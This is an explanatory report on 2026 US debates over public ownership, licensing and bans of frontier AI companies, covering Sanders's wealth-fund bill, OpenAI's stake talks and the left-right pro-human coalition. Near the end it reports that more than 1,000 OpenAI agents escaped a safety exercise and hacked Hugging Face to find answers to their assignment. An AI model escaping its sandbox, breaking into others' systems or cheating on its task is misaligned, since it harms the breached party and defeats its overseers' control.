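# Political coalitions for and against public control of frontier AI

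## What public control of AI companies means and how it became a political question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and also the few companies that build them. In the United States the main companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. In 2026 American politicians began to argue seriously about whether government should own, license or halt these companies. They did not divide along party lines. For example, a socialist senator, a Republican president and the head of OpenAI were on roughly the same side about whether the public should hold shares in AI companies.

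Frontier AI companies are easier to control because there are so few of them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a government would need an enormous staff to supervise every business that uses AI, but not to regulate a handful of developers.

Public control, in the broad sense, is any arrangement that lets government decide or block what a frontier AI company does. Nationalisation, in which the state takes full or partial ownership of a company, is one form. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls outright seizure "only the outer edge of a broader continuum". Much of that continuum is called soft nationalisation, in which government gains power over a company through contracts, security rules and reviews without owning it. The term comes from *Soft Nationalization*, an analysis by the research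 group Convergence Analysis. The group expects Washington to add such powers one at a time as security worries grow, and to take companies over only as a last resort. In a discussion of the analysis, one of its authors distinguished owning frontier AI from controlling it, and much of the later debate depends on that distinction.

### The forms, from weakest to strongest

The mildest arrangement is voluntary review, in which a company lets government experts examine a model before release but still decides whether to release it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a 30-day process of this kind, which The Cairo Review describes as "state access without formal state control". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promises government testers early access to the company's models and their safeguards, with company engineers working alongside the testers. It is unclear how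 voluntary such review will remain, since several AI executives already believe, according to The Cairo Review, that officials expect early access whether or not any rule requires it.

Under mandatory licensing, a company needs permission to train or release a model, and officials can refuse or attach conditions. Nuclear power is the usual comparison. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the United States has let private firms work with nuclear technology only under strict rules. China already makes AI companies register their models. Trump's June order rejects licensing.

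Governments can also try to dictate how a company's models are used without passing a new law, through contracts and existing emergency powers. Their success depends on how much the company needs the government and on what the courts will allow. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested both limits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to lift most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. If it refused, the department would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might invoke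 the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

The court later said that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. When the deadline came, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. On 27 August the court held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, though the department remains free to choose its suppliers. A week later, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) quoted a senior official saying that the designation still stood.

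Export controls worked faster. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government barred foreign nationals from using them because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) described the outcome as "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government had kept the models off the world market for more than two weeks without holding shares in Anthropic or having licensing power.

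A minority stake can be much weaker than any of these forms of control, although it sounds stronger. An equity stake is a share in the ownership of a company, and it may or may not carry votes. In August 2025 the American chipmaker Intel agreed to sell the US government 9.9% of its stock for $8.9 billion. The government got no board seat and no special right to information, and it promised to vote with the board on nearly everything. It has a financial interest in Intel but almost no power over the company's decisions. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) offers as precedents public funds with much the same kind of interest: the California pension fund CalPERS and the state funds of Norway, Abu Dhabi and Alaska. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes talks about a smaller stake, in OpenAI. Other governments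 invest in AI companies to have an AI industry of their own. *Public ownership of AI?* (Hajdari) reports that Britain started a £500 million fund in April 2026 to invest in British AI companies.

A golden share is a single share that lets its holder veto certain company decisions. It may have no value as an investment. The American model comes from US Steel, which the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought in June 2025. As a condition of approving the sale, Trump obtained a share that lets the government appoint one director and veto plant closures, the transfer of jobs abroad, a move of the headquarters and some other decisions. The Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* recounts the share's first use. In September 2025 US Steel announced that it would close its works at Granite City, Illinois, and cut eight hundred jobs.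 The administration vetoed the closure, and the company complied. The term is also used more loosely. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, for instance, applies it to partial equity stakes in general, although the government's stake in Intel, unlike its share in US Steel, carries no veto.

With majority ownership, government could decide whatever owners decide, including who runs the company, which models it builds, when it releases them and whom it employs. France nationalized its gas, electricity and coal industries between 1944 and 1946. According to Hajdari, roughly 200 generating companies and 1,150 local distributors had supplied French electricity until then. The United States has also used majority ownership, though with less commitment. After General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the government held most of its shares, and OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government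 $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) puts the eventual loss on them at about $10 billion. Early in 2026 the Trump administration considered taking 90% of Spirit Airlines, but the two sides never reached a deal and the airline shut down.

The strictest form of public control is a ban, in which the government forbids anyone to build a certain kind of system, either outright or until some condition is met. Nuclear technology is again the comparison, because no private company may make nuclear weapons. Campaigners usually want a ban to cover superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, but not existing chatbots.

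### Four reasons for wanting control

People want public control for the sake of jobs, shared wealth, safety or national security. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, lists the same four reasons, "safety, security, job protection, wealth-sharing", as the arguments people make for political control of every powerful new technology. Advocates often combine them. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) invokes the reader's job, freedom and life in a single sentence. But someone who holds only one of these reasons would have no cause to choose the same form of control as someone who holds another.

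The Granite City veto shows that a golden share can protect workers at the company that issued it. But most of the jobs that AI threatens are at firms that buy the software, and a veto at OpenAI would not stop a bank from replacing its clerks. Rules on layoffs, or on how employers use AI, would address worries about job losses better than any kind of ownership.

Sharing the wealth from AI does call for public ownership, and the natural way to arrange it is a public wealth fund (also called a sovereign wealth fund), which holds shares for citizens and may pay them dividends. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, compares the most direct version to the yearly payments Alaska makes to its residents from investments linked to its natural resources. Voting rights hardly matter for this purpose, and Kalash would cap or suspend them. Kalash also worries that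 a state that profits from an AI company will be slower to investigate it.

That worry is greater for people concerned about safety. Paying citizens a dividend from a dangerous model does not make it safer, and a shareholder has some reason to want the model on sale. Safety is a reason to favour licensing or a ban, which apply to a company whoever owns it. The pro-human coalition focuses on limits of this sort. It is an alliance of left, right, union and religious groups that formed around the Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026.

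Concern for national security leads to review, contracts and emergency powers, and in the extreme case to a state project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three ways Washington could set one up: nationalising the developers, starting its own project or forming a partnership with the companies. National security aims can also conflict directly with safety. An official who fears that China will get ahead may want government control to speed up the work, while someone who fears the technology itself wants government to be able to stop it.

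### How the question reached politics

People who write about AI policy have discussed the idea for a few years. Charles Jennings, a former AI executive, argued in Politico in 2023 that nationalisation was the only way to control AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, predicted in a 2024 essay that the US government would end up running the effort to build superintelligence. In 2023 President Biden took the smaller step of using the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety tests to the government.

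Ownership then became easier to imagine because a Republican administration started buying shares in companies, and because the Anthropic dispute turned a speculative question about who commands a frontier model into a news story. By June 2026 the administration held interests in roughly 20 companies, according to an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Nationalization has since come up in Congress. The Cairo Review found the phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and read it as contingency planning more than a policy anyone meant to carry out soon.

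Meanwhile, the public was growing more uneasy about data centres and work. In a 2025 Harvard poll cited in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026), about 70% of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects.

In the first week of June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a bill to give the public half of the largest AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked to meet Sanders and said he also wanted the public to have equity, though not 50%. By Friday Trump was telling reporters that Americans might become partners in the industry, hours after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had publicly attacked nationalisation. In the same week, members of both parties in Congress released a framework for federal AI rules that would temporarily preempt, or override, many state AI laws.

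The main events from the Intel deal to the end of 2026 run as follows.

- 22 August 2025: Intel agrees to sell the US government a 9.9% stake.
- 27 February 2026: Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.
- April 2026: OpenAI proposes a public wealth fund.
- 2 June 2026: Sanders announces the 50% bill, and Trump signs the order on voluntary review.
- 5 June 2026: Trump speaks in favour of a public stake in AI companies.
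- 12 June 2026: The government imposes export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and keeps them until 30 June.
- 2 July 2026: Abdullahi covers a report that OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5% of the company.
- 27 August 2026: A federal court rules that the government's measures against Anthropic were unlawful.
- 3 September 2026: The Pentagon says that Anthropic remains a supply chain risk.
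- 22 October 2026: Progressives are considering how they would use government stakes after the 2028 election, according to Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*.
- 3 November 2026: Americans vote in the midterm elections.

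## Proposals to give the public a share of AI companies

The two main proposals for public ownership of AI companies are Sanders's bill, which would give the public a 50% stake, and the much smaller stake that OpenAI has discussed with the Trump administration. Both sides talk of a public wealth fund and cite Alaska's, but their aims differ. Sanders mainly wants the public to be able to block company decisions, whereas Altman argues for sharing the gains.

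### The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers many more companies than the frontier developers. It applies to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, AI services or advanced robotics. The hardware category includes the chips and networking equipment that go into AI data centres. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust every year as training methods improved. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, the tax would therefore fall on chipmakers such as Nvidia, cloud companies and the larger makers of industrial robots.

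The $200 million test is based on gross receipts, so a company that loses money can still qualify. *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (Reason, 2026), an otherwise hostile article, called that choice "savvy" because most AI companies have yet to make a profit.

The bill would give companies that do other things besides AI 90 days to move their AI business into a separate company, which could not share directors with the old one or belong to it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, would have to separate Gemini and the data centres behind it from its search and advertising business, and SpaceX could no longer own xAI. The government would then take its half of the AI company only.

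Each company would pay the tax by issuing new stock to the Treasury until the government held 50% of every class of share, so founders could not keep a class with extra votes to themselves. Existing investors would keep their shares, but those shares would represent half as much of the company as before. A company's charter could not prevent this. American Action Forum pointed out in *An End to AI Competition* that companies normally need a vote of the board or the shareholders before they issue new stock, and that the bill would override this requirement. It is also disputed whether the Constitution lets Congress take shares without paying for them.

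Although Sanders calls this a one-time tax, the bill would also require a company that later issued shares, for instance to pay its employees, to issue an equal number to the government. Without that rule, the public's half would shrink with every funding round. If a company underpaid, the Treasury would calculate the penalty as if the tax rate were 60%. A company that moved abroad to avoid the tax would generally still count as American if the same shareholders owned most of it.

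A new seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. One seat would be reserved for labour and others for people with experience of AI, privacy, large investment funds, and public safety or national security. The commission would vote the shares and elect as many directors as its votes allowed. Sanders had promised the government equal representation on each board in his New York Times article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. Directors elected by the commission would have a duty to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, and other shareholders could not sue them for putting those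 goals ahead of profit.

Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments to Americans and on services such as health care, education and housing. Sen. Bernie Sanders' press release *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund at $7 trillion and the first payments at more than $1,000 a person. These figures are consistent, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. But payments of that size would leave nothing for the other services. The bill only authorises the spending, so Congress would still have to vote to provide the money.

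The $7 trillion figure depends on the bill covering a wide range of companies. For a half stake to be worth that much, the companies must be worth $14 trillion in total. Investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion in 2026, so half of OpenAI would supply around 6% of the fund. Most of the rest would have to come from chipmakers and the AI arms of the big technology companies, and those arms have no market price because nobody can buy shares in them separately. Neither the press release nor the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* from Sanders's office breaks the figure down by company.

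A more serious problem is where the cash would come from. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, and acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. Companies normally pay the same dividend on every share of a class, so to give the fund $350 billion a year they would have to pay their private shareholders about the same amount. The total would be about $700 billion a year, in an industry whose best-known startups mostly lose money. Alaska's fund does not have this problem because it began with cash from oil and invests it across the financial markets, while Sanders's fund would begin with shares in one industry and have to keep them.

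Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June, and it went to the Senate Finance Committee the same day. Two months later, BillTrack50's tracking page, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), still listed a single sponsor and no further action. Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. MoveOn, a progressive campaign group, started a petition for it, *Tell Congress*. The Center Square, a news service, cited one policy analyst who called the idea "nutty" and others who expected it to drive AI companies offshore.

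By September, Sanders was also promoting a second bill, with the progressive congressman Greg Casar. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Under the first bill, the commissioners would instead have had to vote down dangerous systems company by company.

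### Why half, and why some want more

Sanders argues that "when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth," and that AI companies built their products from something that belonged to everybody. Models learned from books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations produced over generations, and Sanders quotes Altman describing the training material in much the same way. Sanders compares this common knowledge to the oil that financed public funds in Alaska and Norway. Norway's fund is now worth more than $2 trillion.

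The case for a public share based on training data combines two arguments. The first is that the companies took the work of writers and artists without permission or payment. On that argument, the companies owe those writers and artists, and it is not obvious why a retired miner should get the same payment as a novelist whose books went into the training data. The second is that models draw on an inheritance of language and knowledge that nobody owns, which is a much better reason to pay everyone equally. Sanders leaned towards the second argument at a press conference covered by Broadband Breakfast, when he counted "every tweet that you send out, every email that you send out" as part of AI.

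The comparison with oil is imperfect because burning oil uses it up, while training a model on a book does not use up the book. Sanders could reply that people made the material that models learn from, which arguably gives them a better claim to it than to oil they happened to live above.

Neither argument justifies a share of 50% in particular. Common knowledge might justify a public share of 5% or 95%, depending on how much of the value one credits to the engineers who built the models and the investors who paid for the computers. The 50% figure comes from Sanders's other aim, which is to give the public decision-making power. His team told Cappelletti and Kim that the public needs half for that.

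Some on the left think half is too little. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that the case for going further is stronger than most people realise. AI executives themselves predict that AI will soon destroy the livelihoods of much of the population, and the article argues that if they are right, the people building it can hardly complain that partial nationalisation is unfair to them. This is a good reply to executives who make such predictions, but it has less force if the predictions are hype, as many of the industry's critics believe. It also does not show why the public should own everything instead of half.

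Ackerman's appeal to jobs, freedom and survival, published in Zeteo in October, points to a better reason for public control, because all three depend on who runs the companies. Under Sanders's bill, private investors would still own half of each company and would still want it to maximise profit.

Governments could also tax AI wealth without owning any of it. In a June essay quoted by Roll Call, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for long-term income support if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Sanders lists Anthropic as a supporter of his general idea, which is somewhat fair because the company has also proposed national funds with stakes in AI. He also lists Musk, who discusses federal cheques in the quoted remark but does not mention shares.

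### The minority stake

OpenAI took its own proposal to the Trump administration long before Sanders had a bill. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company first approached the White House more than a year earlier. In April 2026, OpenAI published a version of the idea in a policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, "including those not invested in financial markets".

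Sebastian Mallaby, an economics writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, explained the reasoning behind these proposals in the podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (Patterson and Mallaby). The richest 1% of Americans own nearly a third of the country's wealth, and the bottom half own about 2.5%. If AI makes owning capital more profitable and work less so, that gap will widen, and people who live on wages will not share in the gains unless someone gives them shares. Because this argument is about distribution, a stake without voting rights would satisfy it.

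Altman and Sanders also disagreed on this point when they met for nearly an hour in Sanders's Senate office on 3 June. Altman hoped they could campaign together for the general idea of public equity. Sanders pressed him on the 50% figure and on the AI industry's growing election spending. Sanders's spokesman told Cappelletti and Kim that Altman "did not commit to any of those", while Altman described the conversation as "great". Two weeks later Sanders said he had to go further than Altman because the public needed "the ability to stand up and say no".

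Trump's version was vaguer than either. On 5 June he said "pieces could be given to the American public", but did not say how large they would be or who would hold them. When reporters mentioned Sanders, he replied that his own voters and Sanders's "aren't that far apart" on economics. According to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026), Vice President JD Vance also indicated in June that the White House would support owning stock in AI companies.

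Lichtenberg reported that the administration already owned shares in roughly 20 companies by the Cato Institute's count, including IBM, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and the rare-earth miner MP Materials. By July the Council on Foreign Relations had counted 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion, spread across the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and a federal development bank. Patterson, Mallaby's co-host, complained that no single law authorised this portfolio and that nobody seemed to be in charge of it.

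These holdings also don't pay the public anything directly. Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds at Tufts University, notes that the income goes back to the government and isn't earmarked for any particular use. Trump floated an American sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but by the end of July 2026 his administration had done little to create one. If the AI "partnership" followed the pattern of the existing deals, the American public would be a partner only through the government's stock.

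On 2 July the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake and had proposed that other American AI companies do the same. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report (*OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026), and it was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals would agree. According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), the shares would go into one government fund modelled on Alaska's, and a deal of that size would probably need an act of Congress.

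The timing suggests another motive besides sharing the wealth. A week earlier, OpenAI had delayed the wide release of its model GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The government had lifted its controls on Anthropic's models two days before the report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to stock market investors, who would care a great deal about whether the government might block the next product. Reuters observed that a stake could help OpenAI "sweeten ties" with the administration.

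The talks were at an early stage in July. On 31 July Schena still discussed government ownership of AI shares as a possibility. Patterson expected nothing from Congress before the midterms, although a House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would have given the administration's existing stakes a legal framework. It is unclear whether the talks with OpenAI continued into the autumn.

### What 5% and 50% would be worth

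To compare the proposals using one company, suppose OpenAI is worth $850 billion, there are 340 million Americans, and a public fund pays out 5% of the fund's value each year, as Sanders proposes.

| | 5% stake | 50% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the public's shares | $42.5 billion | $425 billion |
| Value per American | $125 | $1,250 |
| Yearly payment per American | $6.25 | $62.50 |
| New shares issued by a company that has 100 | about 5.3 | 100 |
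| What is left of an existing 1% holding | 0.95% | 0.5% |

The $125 and $1,250 are the value of each person's portion of shares that the fund would keep, so nobody would receive them as cash. People would notice the yearly payment, which would be only about the price of a coffee if the fund held just a 5% stake in OpenAI.

Issuing new shares increases the total, so a company has to issue more than 5% of its existing shares to give the government a 5% stake. If a company with 100 shares gives the government five new ones, the government holds 5 out of 105, or about 4.8%. The company would have to issue about 5.3 new shares for the government to hold 5%, and 100 for it to hold 50%.

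In both cases the existing owners, including employees who hold stock, bear the whole cost. When a company sells new shares, it gets money for them, so the old owners have a smaller part of a richer company. A company that gives shares away, or pays them as tax, gets nothing for them, which leaves its old owners with a smaller part of the same company. At OpenAI, the existing owners would give up $42.5 billion in one case and $425 billion in the other.

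A 5% stake in the whole industry would be worth more. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, and his $7 trillion estimate for a 50% stake in them is right, the fund would hold $700 billion and could pay each American about $103 a year. The July proposal mentioned only the leading AI companies, so both figures would be lower. AI companies would have to become at least ten times as valuable for Altman's version to pay as much as Sanders's first-year estimate. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy may find that plausible, but the smaller stake would pay a good dividend only if the industry's most optimistic forecasts came true.

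### The bailout objection

Many of these companies lose a lot of money. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI projections of a $14 billion loss for 2026 and $44 billion in total losses from 2023 to 2029. In 2025 xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations on revenue of $3.2 billion. Anthropic, however, was on course for its first profitable quarter. Lichtenberg described a stake in companies losing money at this rate as a disguised bailout.

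Whether a public stake in an AI company would resemble a bailout depends on how the government gets the shares. If it bought them from the company, as it did at Intel, 5% of OpenAI would cost more than $40 billion, about three times the company's expected loss for the year, and the purchase would look a lot like a bailout. But Sanders wants to take the shares as a tax, and OpenAI has talked about giving them away. The company would receive no public money in either case.

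The fund would own half the shares in the AI companies, so if they lost value, it would bear half the loss and people's yearly payments would fall. Sanders's claim that "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government" is therefore too strong, although the government could not lose an investment because it would not have put any money in.

A government stake can also help a company even when the government gives it no money. Mallaby suspects that Altman wants to show investors that the government supports OpenAI and will send it business, which would make its shares easier to sell. After the government became Intel's largest shareholder, for example, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the heads of other technology companies, including Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Intel's share price rose by almost 400%, far more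 than other chipmakers' did.

Patterson was not convinced that OpenAI needs this kind of help, since it has ample access to capital. Mallaby answered that its last funding round, which the company put at $122 billion, had raised only about a third of that. They did not settle the matter, but even a financially healthy company would welcome having the government sell on its behalf.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, worries that a government that owned half of the AI industry would later have a reason to make sure it never failed. The bill tries to prevent this by banning any use of the fund's money to rescue an AI company, but Congress could still pay for a rescue out of ordinary taxes. It would be under more pressure to do so if every household received a payment that depended on AI companies' profits.

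The government sold its 60% stake in General Motors, and the 92% stake in the insurer AIG that it took on in the 2008 financial crisis, within about five years. Sanders's fund could not sell its shares. A 5% stake creates the same temptation to protect the company, on a smaller scale. Few voters would miss $6.25 a year if OpenAI collapsed, but a president who had announced the partnership might want to prevent the collapse.

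## The left-right alliance for limits on AI

Limits on the technology itself have wider backing than Sanders's ownership bill. Supporters include trade unions, evangelical leaders, several Republicans in Congress and Steve Bannon, Trump's former White House strategist, who now hosts the *War Room* show. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned about the dangers of powerful technologies since 2014, did much to bring them together.

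### New Orleans and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute hosted a meeting in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026. The guest list, published with its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), includes two people from the conservative Heritage Foundation, the head of analytics at the American Civil Liberties Union, and Joe Allen, the technology editor of *War Room*. It also includes someone from the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation; the head of PauseAI US, which wants to halt AI development; and Joann Bogard, an Indiana mother whose son died attempting a "choking challenge" he had seen on social media.

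Hardin (2026) says in the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, that the participants wrote the declaration over several workshops and finished it after New Orleans. They published it on 4 March. The unions that signed include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the consumer group Public Citizen also signed. Individual signatories include Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

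Some of those who came to New Orleans did not sign as organisations. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the signatories' website, displays the logos of 42 groups, but not those of Heritage or the ACLU.

Only one of the declaration's 33 principles mentions superintelligence. Others would ban chatbots that foster emotional dependence in children, require labels on AI-generated content, deny AI systems legal personhood and give people the right to delete their data from training sets. Like drugs, chatbots would have to pass tests before release, to check whether they make users more suicidal. Executives could face criminal penalties if their systems caused a catastrophe.

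This breadth largely explains how the alliance was possible. A union that fears for its members' jobs, a pastor who fears that chatbots will replace friends and family, and a researcher who fears human extinction can each find a principle that addresses their worry, and they only have to tolerate the rest. They don't have to accept every word, since signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles. Each group can also present the text differently to its own supporters. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition from a progressive campaign group, presents it as a stand against billionaires such as Musk and Altman. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies presented it in the press release as a defence of the family against a "transhumanist project".

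The principles require powerful AI systems to have an off switch and forbid designing systems to resist shutdown or improve themselves autonomously. If it is not obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system, independent overseers with the power to forbid it must review it before anyone builds it. Nobody may develop superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely.

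The economic principles are much vaguer. The signatories want the benefits of AI "shared broadly" and oppose bailouts, but they don't specify a tax, dividend or public stake. The principles probably had to be vague for both conservatives and progressives to sign them.

### The populist right's own case

Conservatives who want limits on AI see the cause as their own, not as one borrowed from the left. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, leads a group called Humans First. She argues that the companies building AI are the same ones that banned Trump from their platforms and silenced people who questioned the official account of COVID. On that view, leaving AI to them means trusting people who have already used their power against conservatives. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that she got involved because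 of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults to commit crimes or kill themselves.

Humans First began as a mixed group of left and right. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes a meeting the group held in a New York church hall in March, where Allen represented Trump's movement and one of the organisers was Jeremy Ornstein, who had made his name in the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later Humans First relaunched under Kremer as a group of "grassroots conservatives". She said the mixed version "just wasn't going to work" because left and right operate differently and use different words. The wider alliance has so far avoided this problem by asking its members to sign the same text and share a stage, which is easier than running an organisation together.

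On 18 May, Humans First published a letter in which more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, asked the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful new models before release. They were asking for licensing, one of the stronger forms of public control, although they usually want the federal government to do less. Two weeks later Trump signed his order on voluntary review, which provided for examination but not approval.

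Bannon's argument is about power as much as safety. He says that AI executives lied about the dangers of racing ahead without safeguards, and that Americans will not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore." Sanders also calls these people "oligarchs", so the two sides may speak more alike than Kremer thinks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* notes that he and Bannon were already united in opposing data centres. Humans First has also taken up that issue, with a 35-stop bus tour called the "Data Center Revolt".

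### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute brought the left and right together again on 15 September, at an invitation-only event in a Washington hotel that C-SPAN broadcast live. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for slower AI development. Trump answered that their warnings were exaggerated. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that the companies were responsible for policing safety and that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States.

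Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other. Sanders said that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie" and that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. He wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI, and he challenged AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who favour regulation. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that Bannon also pressed for tougher restrictions but wanted to cut China off from American AI first.

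The other politicians on the programme included two Republicans, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Representative Chip Roy of Texas, and two Democrats, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. Roy said that "God gave us dominion over this planet," a religious version of the declaration's principle that humans must stay in charge. Blackburn has her own bill, which would make developers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm to users and require certain companies to report AI-related layoffs every quarter, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*.

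The speakers agreed that AI needed stronger safeguards, but they wanted different ones. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers spoke for the unions. Weingarten had told Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, that she wanted politicians to "make safety as important as innovation." Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, came to ask Congress to protect children from social media as well as AI. She told Curi that parents like her would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's online safety.

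The assembly also launched a formal organisation, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, with more than 50 member groups. Its founders include Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, and Frank McCourt, the businessman behind Project Liberty, which campaigns for people to control their own data. The coalition plans to coordinate policy work at state, federal and international level, help to build safer AI systems, test campaign messages, create demand for better products and work with countries other than the United States and China. This agenda is much milder than some of the speeches at the launch, because it includes building AI systems and creating a market for them but not a ban on superintelligence.

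The more confrontational plan was a "freeze AI" campaign with a national walkout on 20 October. World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) reported the plan in September, but it is unclear whether the walkout took place or how many people joined. Most of the state legislatures the coalition hopes to influence start meeting in January, so its first real test will come in 2027.

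### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Eight days after the assembly, Sanders and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They had announced the bill on 3 September, and Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* gives two main reasons for the ban and quotes Casar's complaint that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck." The first reason is a series of incidents in which AI systems broke into other companies' computers. In the best known, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to their assignment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.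 The second reason is that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and in the sponsors' view none had done anything serious to keep that promise.

Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence in the United States. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

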